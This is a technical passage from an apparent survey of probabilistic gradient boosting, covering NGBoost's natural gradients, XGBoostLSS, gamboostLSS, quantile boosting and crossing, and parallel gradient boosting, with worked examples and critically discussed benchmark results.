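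With $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$, the ordinary gradient is $(-z/\sigma,\;1-z^2)$. Under the forecast, z is a standard normal variable, so $\mathbb E[z^2]=1$, $\mathbb E[z^4]=3$ and the odd powers average zero. The diagonal entries are therefore $1/\sigma^2$ and $1-2+3=2$, and the others are zero:

$$\mathcal I=\begin{pmatrix}1/\sigma^2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \tilde\nabla S=\Big(\mu-y,\;\tfrac12\big(1-z^2\big)\Big).$$

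In the example, the natural gradient is (−6, −4). A step of 0.1 takes μ to 0.6 and σ to 2.98. If the parameter were σ or σ², the same step would take σ to 2.80 or 2.68, so the choice of parameter matters much less. Duan and colleagues note that with finite steps, the natural gradient is no longer exactly independent of the parameterization.

Duan and colleagues also extend the natural gradient to other proper scores. For the CRPS, the matrix to invert is $2\int\nabla F(t)\,\nabla F(t)^{\top}dt$, where F is the forecast CDF. *Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) uses this version to forecast electricity prices.

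### Examples that start near the mean

Boosting starts with the same distribution for every case. For the four past bicycle sales, this is a normal distribution with mean 65 and standard deviation 19.7. The table shows how one round at a learning rate of 0.1 would change it if the trees reproduced every gradient exactly.

| Bicycle | Price | Mean, ordinary gradient | σ, ordinary gradient | Mean, natural gradient | σ, natural gradient |
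|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | +0.008 | +14% | +3.00 | +7% |
| B | 65 | 0 | −10% | 0 | −5% |
| C | 60 | −0.001 | −9% | −0.50 | −5% |
| D | 40 | −0.006 | +6% | −2.50 | +3% |

Ordinary gradients raise the mean for bicycle A by less than a cent and mainly narrow the forecasts for B and C. Duan and colleagues call examples like B and C "lucky" because their outcomes happen to lie near the starting mean. As σ shrinks for these examples, the factor 1/σ² makes their gradients for μ larger, so trees fitted by least squares concentrate on them and start to fit their noise.

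For A, by contrast, σ grows to about 30, the distance between the price and the forecast mean. At that width, μ moves by a third of a cent per round. The model therefore overfits the examples in the middle and underfits those at the ends, as Duan and colleagues show with a simulated dataset. With the natural gradient, μ for A covers a tenth of the remaining distance each round, whatever σ is.

### gamboostLSS and unequal steps

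The gamboostLSS package uses ordinary gradients and updates the parameters in turn. Each base learner normally uses one feature, for example as a straight line or a smooth curve. A round works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient for μ and fit every base learner to it separately.
2. Add a small fraction, usually a tenth, of the one that fits best.
3. Compute the gradient for σ at the new μ, and choose and add a base learner in the same way.
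4. Continue with any remaining parameters.

A feature that never fits best stays out of the model, so the method selects features during fitting and can handle more features than observations. It also produces readable results, with separate effects for the mean and the spread. Hofner and colleagues used it to model the growth of 4,000 children in India from the age and body mass index of mother and child and their district. Each child gets its own prediction interval because the spread also depends on these features.

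The parameters overfit at different rates, so each needs its own stopping round. Trying ten stopping rounds for each of two parameters means comparing 100 combinations, and four parameters mean 10,000. A later version updates only one parameter in each round, the one that lowers the loss most, so there is only one stopping round to choose. But this makes the difference in scale more harmful. When σ is large, a fixed small step in μ hardly lowers the loss, so the algorithm keeps updating σ.

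Zhang, Hepp and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Step-Length Selection in Gradient Boosting for Generalized Additive Models*, proposed to calculate the best step for each parameter in every round and take a tenth of it. If the chosen base learner predicts $h_i$ for case i, the best step for μ is

$$\nu^*_\mu=\frac{\sum_i h_i^2}{\sum_i h_i^2/\sigma_i^2}.$$

This equals σ² when all cases have the same σ. For log σ, the best step approaches 1/2 as boosting continues. The values σ² and 1/2 are the diagonal entries of the inverse Fisher information, so the adaptive steps come close to the natural gradient, although they are derived differently.

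Zhang and colleagues tested this on the Indian growth data, where the best step for μ was above 20,000. With the usual fixed step and at most 2,000 rounds, the model of the mean used only the child's age and gave it a slope of −0.04 per month. The standard statistical fit and the model with adaptive steps both gave a slope of −5.85.

Their simulation is less convincing. It had 500 observations with a standard deviation of about 150, while the features moved the mean by only a few units. With fixed steps, boosting never updated μ in 39 of 100 runs, compared with 5 for adaptive steps. But the effects were so small relative to the noise that omitting them did little harm, and the fixed-step estimates had the lowest squared error for all three effects. The adaptive version also included each irrelevant feature in the model of the mean in more than 70 runs, compared with about 20 with fixed steps.

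### XGBoostLSS and second derivatives

Two of the most popular boosting libraries, XGBoost and LightGBM, adjust the size of each step with second derivatives, a method known as Newton boosting. If G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives over the cases in a leaf, the leaf value is

$$w=-\frac{G}{H+\lambda},$$

where λ is a penalty on large values. März (2019), in *XGBoostLSS*, applied this to the parameters of a distribution. The 2019 version first fits each parameter while keeping the others constant, and then refits them in turn until the total log score settles. März and Kneib (2022), in *Distributional Gradient Boosting Machines*, instead add one tree per parameter in every round, and they support LightGBM as well.

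For the normal distribution, the second derivatives are 1/σ² for μ and 2z² for log σ. The first equals the Fisher information, so without the penalty a leaf's step in μ is a weighted average of the residuals, in dollars, as with the natural gradient. But the penalty can shrink this step by an amount that depends on the units. For 100 sales with σ = 19.7, H is 0.26, so λ = 1 cuts the step to about a fifth. With prices in hundreds of dollars, H is about 2,600 and the penalty has almost no effect. März and Kneib divided all outcomes by 100 in their benchmark to stabilise the derivatives.

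For log σ, the second derivative is 2z², which averages 2 under the forecast, again the Fisher information. For a single case it can be almost zero. If z = 0.1, the Newton step would lower log σ by about 50, leaving almost no spread. The penalty and the other cases in the leaf usually prevent this.

On a dataset of concrete strengths, the LightGBM version had a CRPS of 1.62, compared with 2.52 for NGBoost, which uses natural gradients. On a dataset of 45,730 proteins, the LightGBM version took 0.14 minutes and NGBoost took 3.6 minutes. The difference in speed is informative, but the difference in accuracy is less so because März and Kneib did not tune the models. All of them ran for 1,000 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.1 for the LightGBM version and 0.01 for NGBoost, so NGBoost may have stopped too early.

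### NGBoost and CatBoost

NGBoost, by Duan and colleagues, works with any family that has continuous parameters and any proper score for which one can compute the natural gradient:

1. Find the single set of parameters $\theta^{(0)}$ with the lowest total score on the training data, and assign it to every example.
2. Compute the natural gradient for each example at its current parameters.
3. Fit one tree per parameter to that parameter's part of the gradient.
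4. Choose one scaling factor ρ for all the trees. Start at 1 and halve it until the total score improves.
5. Subtract ηρ times the trees' predictions from the parameters, where η is the learning rate, and go back to step 2.

After M rounds, the parameters for a new case are

$$\theta(x)=\theta^{(0)}-\eta\sum_{m=1}^{M}\rho^{(m)}f^{(m)}(x).$$

In the bicycle example with stumps, both trees in the first round separate A from the others. With η = 0.1, the forecast for A gets a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 21.0, and the other three get 64 and 19.3. The forecast for A widens at first because A's price is far from the starting mean, and it narrows again once the mean catches up. It would then keep narrowing without limit, because A is the only one-year-old bicycle and the log score on the training data keeps improving as σ approaches zero. Early stopping on separate data is therefore even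 more important here than with squared error, which can't fall below zero.

*From Point to probabilistic gradient boosting for claim frequency and severity prediction* (2024) points out that other boosting algorithms use a tree only to group the cases and then recalculate the leaf values. NGBoost adds the tree's own predictions instead. A single ρ is enough because the natural gradients are already on suitable scales. NGBoost has to fit one tree per parameter and invert a small matrix for each example, but this adds little computation for families with two parameters.

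CatBoost, a boosting library from Yandex, has a similar mode for the normal distribution, called RMSEWithUncertainty. It minimises the log score with natural gradients and returns a mean and a variance for each case. Each tree corrects both parameters using the same splits, whereas NGBoost grows a separate tree for each parameter. Sharing trees saves time, but a feature that affects only the spread has to compete with features that affect the mean for splits.

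### The 2020 experiments

Duan and colleagues tested NGBoost on ten standard datasets. They held out 10% of the examples for testing and used a fifth of the rest to choose the number of rounds, then retrained on the full 90%. They repeated this 20 times for most datasets. Every forecast was a normal distribution. The trees were up to three levels deep, and the learning rate was 0.01 on all but the largest dataset.

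On the five smallest datasets, with 308 to 1,588 examples, NGBoost had the best log score or one within the margin of error of the best. The competitors included neural networks and Gaussian processes. On the larger datasets, at least one other method did better.

They also removed parts of the algorithm to see what each contributed. These are the log scores on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | NGBoost | Ordinary gradients | Second derivatives | Constant variance |
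|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 0.20 | 3.29 | 4.11 | 2.02 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.94 | 4.21 | 3.22 |
| Wine | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Kin8nm | −0.49 | −0.52 | 0.10 | −0.37 |
| Power | 2.79 | 3.79 | 4.11 | 2.66 |
| Protein | 2.81 | 3.04 | 3.23 | 2.86 |

With ordinary gradients, letting the variance depend on the features gave worse scores on seven of the ten datasets than keeping it constant. With natural gradients, it gave better scores on nine. Some of these gains are uncertain, such as the one on Concrete, where the scores of 3.04 and 3.22 have overlapping margins of error.

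Part of the gap between ordinary and natural gradients probably comes from the outcome's units. The strengths in the Concrete data have a standard deviation of about 16.7 megapascals, so dividing by σ² makes the ordinary steps in μ almost 300 times smaller than the natural ones at the start. Ordinary gradients came closest to NGBoost on Wine and Kin8nm, where the outcomes have standard deviations below 1. Standardising the outcomes might have narrowed the gap on the other datasets.

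The version with second derivatives seems to have learned almost nothing. A normal forecast that ignores all the features would score about 4.23 on Concrete, and this version scored 4.21. The result is therefore weak evidence about XGBoostLSS, which also uses second derivatives but did well in März and Kneib's benchmark.

NGBoost's point predictions were somewhat less accurate than those of standard boosting, which was ahead on nine datasets and tied on the tenth. On Concrete, NGBoost's root mean squared error was 5.06, against 4.46 for standard boosting, though the margins of error overlap here too. Both methods fit their trees for the mean to the residuals, since NGBoost's natural gradient for μ is just the residual with its sign reversed, so the gap more likely comes from tuning. Duan and colleagues adjusted standard boosting's learning rate and tree depth to minimise squared error, whereas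 for NGBoost they chose only the number of rounds, and by log score. The best round for the spread may come before the best round for the mean.

### Several outcomes at once

Some decisions depend on two outcomes together. O'Malley, Lumpkin and colleagues (2021) give the example of rainfall and temperature in *Multivariate Probabilistic Regression with Natural Gradient Boosting*. The probability that both stay below given limits depends on their correlation, which two separate forecasts leave out. If the two outcomes are jointly normal and each has a 50% chance of staying below its limit, the probability that both do is 0.25 when they are independent and 0.13 when their correlation is −0.7.

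A multivariate version of NGBoost predicts a joint normal distribution. Not every table of variances and correlations is valid, so this version writes the inverse of the covariance matrix as $L^{\top}L$, where $L$ is a triangular matrix with exponentials on its diagonal. Any numbers the trees produce then give a valid distribution. With $p$ outcomes, the distribution has $(p^2 + 3p)/2$ parameters, which is 5 for two outcomes and 65 for ten.

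In a simulation with 10,000 examples, the joint model with natural gradients had an average log score 0.04 above that of the true distribution. The excess was 0.83 for separate models of the two outcomes and 74.8 for the joint model with ordinary gradients. O'Malley and colleagues designed this version of the simulation to highlight their method, and the gaps were smaller in the original version. On real measurements of ocean currents, the joint model with natural gradients scored 7.73 and the separate models 7.74, while ordinary gradients again did much worse, at 8.79.

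A copula is a function that combines separately chosen distributions into a joint distribution. *Enhanced variable selection for boosting sparser and less complex models* (2024) builds on a 2022 extension of statistical boosting to copulas. *Joint Distributional Copula Regression for Insurance Claim Frequency and Severity via Boosting* (2026) uses a copula to join the distributions of a count and a continuous outcome.

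### Whether boosting reaches the right parameters

Most proofs that boosting converges require a convex loss, meaning one that never curves downwards in any direction. The log score of a normal forecast is not convex in μ and log σ together. Its matrix of second derivatives has determinant −2z²/σ², where z = (y − μ)/σ and y is the outcome. This is negative unless y equals μ.

Zozoulenko, Falkowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularized Newton Boosting Trees with Global Convergence* that plain Newton boosting can diverge even on a convex loss. They prove that it converges if each step includes an extra penalty proportional to the square root of the gradient's size. But their proof assumes convexity, so it doesn't apply to a normal model in which both the mean and the variance are fitted.

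Schulte and Rügamer (2025), in *Additive Model Boosting*, study the kind of base learners that gamboostLSS uses. In one experiment, the variance part of a normal model diverged at larger learning rates. This is plausible because the curvature 2z² has no upper limit, so no fixed step is safe for every outcome. They also prove that, at least for squared error, the effect of a roughness penalty on boosted smooth curves disappears after enough rounds, so only early stopping keeps the curves smooth.

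Gürlek, de Véricourt and Lee (2024), in *Boosted Generalized Normal Distributions*, avoid the joint problem by splitting it in two. They fit the mean on half of the data with ordinary squared-error boosting, then hold it fixed and boost the spread on the other half. Both problems are convex. Separate data for the spread also helps because residuals tend to be too small on the data that trained the mean. To use all the data for both parameters, they swap the halves and average the results.

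Both estimates provably approach the true values as the data grow, provided the chosen distribution family is correct. The proof covers the normal distribution, but it applies only to this two-stage procedure, not to NGBoost or XGBoostLSS, which fit the parameters together.

### When the family is wrong

If the family is wrong, more data won't fix the forecast. A normal model with enough data still learns the right mean and standard deviation for each case, because these minimise its expected log score. Everything else follows from the assumed bell shape. Suppose a waiting time really has an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 minutes, and therefore a standard deviation of 100 as well:

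| | 0.1 quantile | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile | Probability below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 11 | 230 | 461 | 0% |
| Best normal forecast | −28 | 228 | 333 | 16% |

A decision that needs the 0.9 quantile is almost unaffected, but one that depends on the longest 1% of waits is off by about two hours. März had a similar problem with the rents of 2,053 apartments in Munich, where the normal model's forecasts included negative rents.

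Heavy tails cause errors even when the distribution is symmetric. If outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, about one in 160 is more than four standard deviations from the mean, whereas a normal forecast with the same standard deviation implies one in 16,000. These outliers also distort training, because the gradient for log σ is 1 for a case exactly at the mean but −35 for one six standard deviations away. One outlier can therefore widen the forecast for many ordinary cases in the same leaf.

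When the distribution of outcomes has two peaks, a fitted normal density is highest between them, where outcomes may never occur. The five-year-old bicycles in the earlier example sold for 40 and 60 dollars. The best normal forecast for them has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and its CRPS was worse than that of a forecast giving the two prices equal chances.

Defenders of the approach can reply that the fault lies with the normal distribution, and that richer families are available. Student's t distribution has a parameter for the weight of the tails, and a mixture of two normal distributions can have two peaks:

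$$f(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,N\big(y;\mu_1(x),\sigma_1(x)\big)+\big(1-\pi(x)\big)\,N\big(y;\mu_2(x),\sigma_2(x)\big).$$

With a two-component mixture, boosting has five functions to learn instead of two. The natural gradient is also harder to compute, because the Fisher information matrix of a mixture has no simple formula. If the two components start out identical, the matrix can't be inverted.

März and Kneib tested a more flexible option called a normalizing flow. It learns an increasing curve $h$ that turns the outcome into a standard normal variable, so that $F(y\mid x)=\Phi(h(y\mid x))$. Boosting predicts the curve's coefficients. On the protein data, where the outcomes have two peaks, the curve had 14 coefficients. The flow reduced the CRPS from 1.99 to 1.90, using LightGBM in both cases, but training took 26 minutes instead of 0.14 minutes. On the 1,030 examples of the Concrete data, which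 a normal distribution fits reasonably well, the flow did worse, with a CRPS of 2.15 against 1.62.

Extra flexibility therefore has a drawback when data are limited, so the family is worth choosing carefully. For the Munich rents, März ranked 16 families with a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A four-parameter family came first, but März chose the second-ranked normal distribution for its simplicity.

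This ranking was based on all the rents together, which can mislead because the model needs the right shape for each case given its features. If new bicycles sell for around 90 dollars and old ones for around 50, prices overall have two peaks even if each group is normal. Comparing fitted models on held-out data, with the log score and PIT histograms, avoids this problem.

Knowledge of the subject can also help in choosing the distribution. Gürlek and colleagues forecast how long patients at a large US emergency department would wait for a bed and how long they would then stay in it. Earlier research on queues suggested an exponential distribution for the waits and a log-normal distribution for the stays, meaning that the logarithm of the length of stay is normally distributed. Among patients who arrived at similar times of day, the waits were indeed close to exponential.

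With these families, the boosted models' CRPS was 6.1% lower for waits and 8.8% lower for stays than that of a quantile regression forest, which builds its forecast from past outcomes without assuming a distribution's shape. Simple models with the same families and no boosting already had a CRPS 2.5% and 7.0% lower than the forest's. Most of the improvement for stays therefore came from choosing the right distribution.

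## Boosting a set of quantiles

Boosting can also describe a distribution without assuming a parametric family, by predicting its quantiles. The forecaster picks several levels, such as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, boosts a model for each with the pinball loss, and joins the predicted quantiles into a CDF. *Predicting Regression Probability Distributions with Imperfect Data Through Optimal Transformations* (2020) notes that this approach helps when the usual assumptions about the data are badly wrong but can be less accurate when they hold.

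### Boosting one quantile

For a single quantile at level α, the recipe is ordinary gradient boosting with the pinball loss in place of squared error. The negative gradient takes only two values:

$$g_i=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } y_i>F(x_i),\\ -(1-\alpha) & \text{if } y_i<F(x_i).\end{cases}$$

The gradient shows whether the outcome was above or below the forecast, but not by how much. In a leaf, the mean gradient is α minus the share of outcomes below the forecast. A tree fitted by least squares therefore searches for groups in which this share differs from α. Its leaf values have no units and lie between −(1 − α) and α, so they don't show how many dollars the forecast should move.

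The fourth step of gradient boosting solves this problem because it resets each leaf to the value that lowers the loss most. Friedman showed that for the median, this value is the median of the leaf's residuals, and for level α, it is their α-quantile. One could also choose splits that minimize the absolute error directly, but choosing them by least squares is much faster.

Suppose the current forecast of the 0.9 quantile is 80 dollars for all five bicycles in a leaf:

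| Price | Residual | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | −15 | −0.1 |
| 75 | −5 | −0.1 |
| 82 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 40 | 0.9 |

Adding the mean gradient of 0.5 would raise the forecast by only 50 cents, but the total pinball loss keeps falling until the forecast reaches 120. Between 90 and 120, each extra dollar lowers the loss by 0.9 on the most expensive bicycle and raises it by 0.1 on each of the other four. Above 120, each extra dollar raises the total loss by 0.5. The best leaf value is therefore 40, which would cut the loss from 48.8 to 16.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast rises to 84.

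XGBoost's Newton steps don't work with the pinball loss, because they divide by the second derivative, which is zero wherever it exists. The library's built-in quantile option sets this derivative to 1 for every case, according to *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost* (Yao and Franklin, 2026). The library used to search for the best leaf values, much as Friedman did. Since version 3.4.0, in August 2026, it has used smooth approximations instead, according to XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release* notes (2026).

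One smooth approximation comes from Sluijterman, Kreuwel and colleagues (2024), in *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss*. With $u=y-F$ and a smoothing parameter s, the loss and its second derivative are

$$L(u)=\Big(\alpha-\tfrac12+\tfrac1\pi\arctan\tfrac us\Big)u+\frac s\pi,\qquad L''(u)=\frac{2}{\pi s}\Big(1+\frac{u^2}{s^2}\Big)^{-2}.$$

Earlier smooth versions had second derivatives that were zero or almost zero when the prediction was far from the outcome. At s = 0.1 and a distance of 2, the second derivative of this version is about 1,900 times that of a common exponential version. But it biases high quantiles slightly upward and low ones slightly downward. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend standardising the outcomes and keeping s between 0.05 and 0.1.

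### From quantiles to a distribution

Connecting the forecast quantiles with straight lines gives a CDF. For the bicycle in the first table of the introduction, the 0.65 quantile is 58 dollars and the 0.75 quantile is 65 dollars. The line between them gives a probability of 0.68 that the price is at most 60 dollars, close to the true 0.70.

Because the CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels, the average loss on an evenly spaced grid approximates half the CRPS:

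$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\rho_{\alpha_m}(y-q_m)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CRPS}.$$

If that bicycle sells for 60 and the grid has the ten levels 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, the average pinball loss is 2.90. Twice that is 5.80, which approximates the exact CRPS of 5.67. *CRPS Learning* (2021) notes that this approximation converges to the CRPS as the grid gets denser.

The same grid leaves 5% of the probability below the lowest quantile and 5% above the highest. Training does not determine where in the tails this probability lies, so the forecaster has to assume how it is distributed. Chapelle and colleagues first stretch the CDF so that it runs from 0 to 1 between the outermost quantiles. With 20 levels, this turns the forecast 0.9 quantile into the 0.94 quantile. They then smooth the density with a Laplace kernel, which spreads each bit of probability to both sides in proportion to $e^{-\lambda|y-y'|}$.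 This restores the tails and keeps the log score finite.

They choose λ by cross-validation to minimise the log score, but use the same value for every case. Beyond the outermost quantiles, the density therefore falls at the same rate for a cheap old bicycle as for an expensive new one. After smoothing, the final distribution also no longer has exactly the quantiles the model predicted.

### When quantiles cross

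When a separate model is fitted for each quantile, nothing ensures that the predicted quantiles are in the right order. The models' trees split in different places, so the predicted 0.55 quantile can end up above the 0.65 quantile. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that more than 80% of cases can have at least one such crossing.

The simplest remedy is to sort the forecasts. If the forecasts at levels 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65 are 50, 58 and 54 dollars, sorting gives 50, 54 and 58. *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* (2007) justifies this by treating the forecast at a randomly chosen level as a random price, whose quantiles are the sorted forecasts.

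Chapelle and colleagues instead use isotonic regression, which finds the closest non-decreasing sequence by least squares. Here it gives 50, 56 and 56. The repeated 56 puts a tenth of the probability on exactly 56 dollars, and their smoothing then spreads that probability out.

*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* objects that repaired forecasts no longer minimise the original loss. This matters little for accuracy, because isotonic regression never increases the average pinball loss, a result Chapelle and colleagues cite from earlier work. A second objection is that the model itself still produced impossible probabilities. The repair removes the contradiction but adds no information about the true quantiles.

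Other remedies act during training. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* adds a crossing penalty to the loss and can also sort the forecasts afterwards. Another option is to fit all the quantiles with the same trees, as the 2002 algorithm did for its breakpoints.

Sluijterman and colleagues compared a shared model using the arctan loss with separate XGBoost models on six standard datasets. With s = 0.1, between 0% and 3.2% of neighbouring quantile pairs crossed in the shared model, compared with 5.3% to 29.8% in the separate ones. Neither approach was clearly more accurate. The shared model's average pinball loss was lower on three datasets, higher on two, and the same on the sixth.

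On that sixth dataset, wine ratings, the separate models' 90% intervals covered only 61% of outcomes, although their pinball loss was no worse. Their 0.05 quantiles were slightly but consistently too high. The ratings are whole numbers, so a lower limit of 5.01 instead of 5 excludes every wine rated 5. Sluijterman and colleagues advise adjusting the intervals afterwards using separate data, for example with a conformal correction.

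Their experiment changed both the loss and the trees, so we can't tell which one prevented the crossings. Yao and Franklin tested the two changes separately on fine-particle pollution in northern California in 2018, a year of severe wildfires. They predicted nine quantiles at each of 53 monitoring sites, using models trained on the other sites. Their own loss uses convolution smoothing, which replaces the pinball loss at each point with a weighted average of its values nearby. "Crossing" is the share of cases with at least one crossing.

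| Loss | Smoothing | CRPS, separate trees | Crossing, separate trees | CRPS, shared trees | Crossing, shared trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost's default | none | 1.33 | 36% | 1.18 | 22% |
| Arctan | 0.1 | 1.20 | 29% | 1.20 | 2% |
| Arctan | 1.0 | 2.85 | 1% | 2.85 | 0% |
| Convolution, Gaussian | 0.1 | 2.32 | 84% | 2.53 | 57% |
| Convolution, Gaussian | 0.5 | 1.37 | 5% | 1.36 | 0% |

Sharing trees reduced crossing in every row, usually with little effect on the CRPS. Heavy smoothing also reduced it, but the arctan loss then had more than twice the CRPS. Yao and Franklin favour convolution smoothing, although the default loss with shared trees had the lowest CRPS. Since sorting can repair crossings, a low crossing rate alone is a weak reason to accept a worse score. Threshold probabilities are a better argument for their choice. Pollution exceeded the US daily standard 736 times;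 the tuned convolution model predicted 747 exceedances and the default loss predicted 672.

Shared trees can still produce crossings. Suppose the predicted 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are 20 and 100 dollars for most bicycles in a leaf, but these bicycles sell for between 50 and 70. The leaf's corrections are then about +30 and −30. At a learning rate of 0.1, they change the predictions for another bicycle in the leaf from 55 and 60 to 58 and 57.

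### Extreme levels

In the five-bicycle leaf, the correction depended entirely on the most expensive sale. If that bicycle had sold for 300 dollars, the leaf value would have been 220 instead of 40. The best leaf value is always the largest residual when the leaf has fewer than ten cases at level 0.9, or fewer than 100 at level 0.99. Larger leaves make extreme quantiles more stable, but they pool less similar cases.

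Yao and Franklin found large errors in the tail in a simulation of 50 monitoring sites. The default loss predicted 919 exceedances of 35 micrograms per cubic metre, and 845 occurred. It predicted 1,068 exceedances of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, and only 386 occurred. The two predicted totals can't come from one consistent set of forecasts, since every day above 50 is also above 35. The other quantile losses did about equally badly at the higher threshold. Yao and Franklin attribute the errors there to sparse data. The grid may also have contributed, because it stopped at level 0.95, so exceedance probabilities below 5% depended on an assumption about the tail.

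### One tree for all the quantiles

With separate trees, the computing time grows with the number of levels. Parallel gradient boosting, which Chapelle and colleagues introduced in July 2026, grows one tree per round whatever the number of levels:

1. Start every case at the quantiles of all training outcomes.
2. Pick one of the M levels at random.
3. Compute the two-valued gradient for that level only, and fit one tree to it by least squares.
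4. In each leaf, compute the best correction for every level, not just the one picked. For level α, this is the α-quantile of the residuals from that level's forecasts.
5. Add a small fraction of the corrections to the forecasts and go back to step 2. Stop when the loss on held-out data no longer improves.

Suppose the starting forecasts at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 30, 52 and 80 dollars, and the algorithm picks level 0.9. The tree might then form a leaf with prices of 65, 75, 82, 90 and 120. The residual quantiles are 35 at level 0.1, 30 at level 0.5 and 40 at level 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new forecasts are 33.5, 55 and 84. All three improve, although the algorithm fit the tree using only whether each price was above 80.

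The name comes from a geometric view. The M forecasts for one case are the coordinates of a point. Ordinary boosting moves each point in its own direction, so it has to predict M numbers per case. Parallel gradient boosting moves all the points along one common direction, by different distances. A base learner $h_t(x)$ with a single output can predict these distances:

$$g_t(x)=g_{t-1}(x)+\nu\,h_t(x)\,\gamma_t,\qquad \gamma_t=\arg\min_{\gamma\in\mathbb R^M}\sum_i L\big(y_i,\;g_{t-1}(x_i)+h_t(x_i)\,\gamma\big).$$

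Here $g_t(x)$ is the vector of forecasts after round t. The algorithm fits the base learner along the axis of the level picked in step 2, and γ sets the direction and length of the update. With trees, the software finds a separate γ for each leaf, so cases in the same leaf move in the same direction, but that direction can differ between leaves.

Over many rounds, this method can build any model that separate trees could build. Picking the level at random seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. On ten medical datasets with 50 quantiles, Chapelle and colleagues compared random selection with a greedy version that fits a tree for every level and keeps the best one. The test errors were similar, but the greedy version was far slower.

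### Convergence

Chapelle and colleagues prove that the training loss approaches the lowest value that any combination of the base learners can reach. The main conditions are:

- The loss is a sum of separate parts, one per output.
- Each part is convex and smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change abruptly.
- The base learners are bounded, and the negative of each is also available.
- Predictions that do no worse than the starting model stay within a bounded set.
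- Every output gets its turn infinitely often, and every round finds the best γ.

The proof treats each output separately. In rounds where the method picks that output, it works like ordinary boosting. In all other rounds, the output's loss can't rise, because some choice of γ always leaves its forecast unchanged.

The pinball loss meets the first condition but not the second, since its gradient jumps by 1 where the forecast equals the outcome. The theorem therefore doesn't cover quantile regression, the method's main use. Adding a penalty for quantile crossing would break the first condition too, because it links the forecasts at neighbouring levels. The proof also doesn't cover performance on new cases or the number of boosting rounds needed.

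### Speed and accuracy

Chapelle and colleagues compared parallel gradient boosting with XGBoost on baseball players' salaries. The two had similar test errors for every number of quantiles. XGBoost took more than 50 times as long for 128 quantiles as for one, while parallel gradient boosting took little longer for several dozen than for one. In a simulated example with 20 quantiles, more than half of XGBoost's quantile curves crossed and none of parallel gradient boosting's did, although crossings can still occur with dense grids.

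The software gains some of its speed by sorting each feature into 256 bins and using at most 256 training cases per leaf to compute the corrections.

They also tested the full density estimator against three others on the ten medical datasets. Distributional random forests weight past outcomes by how similar their cases are to the new one. FlexCode builds the density from waves and uses regression to predict the size of each one. LinCDE boosts trees that model the density itself. The table shows the CRPS on six of the datasets, with outcomes scaled to a standard deviation of 1. They used half of the cases for training and half for testing.

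| Dataset | Cases | Parallel gradient boosting | Random forests | FlexCode | LinCDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 97 | 0.400 | 0.561 | 0.468 | 0.454 |
| Blood storage | 315 | 0.559 | 0.554 | 0.569 | 0.552 |
| Alzheimer's | 333 | 0.500 | 0.548 | 0.486 | 0.502 |
| Obstetrics | 823 | 0.174 | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.190 |
| Peak oxygen uptake | 2,231 | 0.242 | 0.267 | 0.347 | 0.268 |
| Parkinson's | 5,875 | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.291 | 0.171 |

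Parallel gradient boosting had the lowest CRPS on five of the ten datasets. On the other five, its CRPS was at most 0.014 higher than the best method's, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits. It was also the fastest method on eight datasets, but on the Parkinson's data it took 46 seconds, compared with 6 for FlexCode and 15 for LinCDE.

The setup of the comparison somewhat favours the new method. The new method's training loss approximates the CRPS, and the random forests and LinCDE ran mostly with default settings. FlexCode used linear regressions, though it can use more flexible ones. The large gap on the Parkinson's data is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on new patients, because the dataset has many recordings from each patient and a random split puts the same patients in both halves.

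A simulation gives clearer evidence that the method learns more than the mean. One of its 15 features shifted the outcome's mean, another changed only the outcome's spread, and the rest were irrelevant. Parallel gradient boosting ranked the spread feature clearly above the irrelevant ones, while the random forests did not.

The number of quantiles needs little tuning. In another simulation, where the outcome had up to six peaks, using more than 20 quantiles brought no significant improvement. The default is twice the square root of the number of training cases, but at least 20.

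### Compared with trees that return vectors

XGBoost's vector-leaf trees also store one number per quantile in each leaf. They choose each split by summing the gain over all the quantiles, so the search takes longer as the number of quantiles grows, whereas parallel gradient boosting uses one quantile per round to choose splits.

A vector-leaf tree can overlook a feature that matters only at the highest quantile levels, as the 2002 algorithm could. Parallel gradient boosting can find such a feature more easily because it sometimes chooses a split using the gradient for the 0.95 quantile alone. But that gradient is noisier than a sum over many levels, so a chance pattern can more easily determine the split.

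Tests reported in XGBoost (2026) suggest that pooling protects against noise. When the developers added many irrelevant features to a simulated classification problem, the loss of models with separate trees rose more than twice as much as that of vector-leaf models. On ten real classification datasets, vector leaves had a lower test loss on nine and used fewer splits on all ten. None of these tests involved quantiles. The developers expect sharing trees to help when the outputs need similar splits, which is not the same as the outputs being correlated.

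XGBoost also offers a compromise, a mode that finds the splits using compressed gradients and then sets the leaf values using the full gradients, as described in *Multiple Outputs*, a page of its manual. The mode comes from an earlier method called SketchBoost, and Chapelle and colleagues describe their own algorithm as a generalization of one version of SketchBoost. They compared their algorithm's speed with that of XGBoost models that grew a tree for every quantile, so its advantage over this mode could be much smaller.

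## Boosting a density of free shape

Boosted quantiles usually give a bumpy density, and a parametric family fixes the density's shape in advance. The methods in this section use smooth functions of the outcome and let the features change the density's shape. *Conditional Transformation Models* (Hothorn, Kneib and Bühlmann, 2012) cites Ridgeway (2002) and Sexton and Laake (2012) as rare earlier studies of boosting algorithms that fit density functions.

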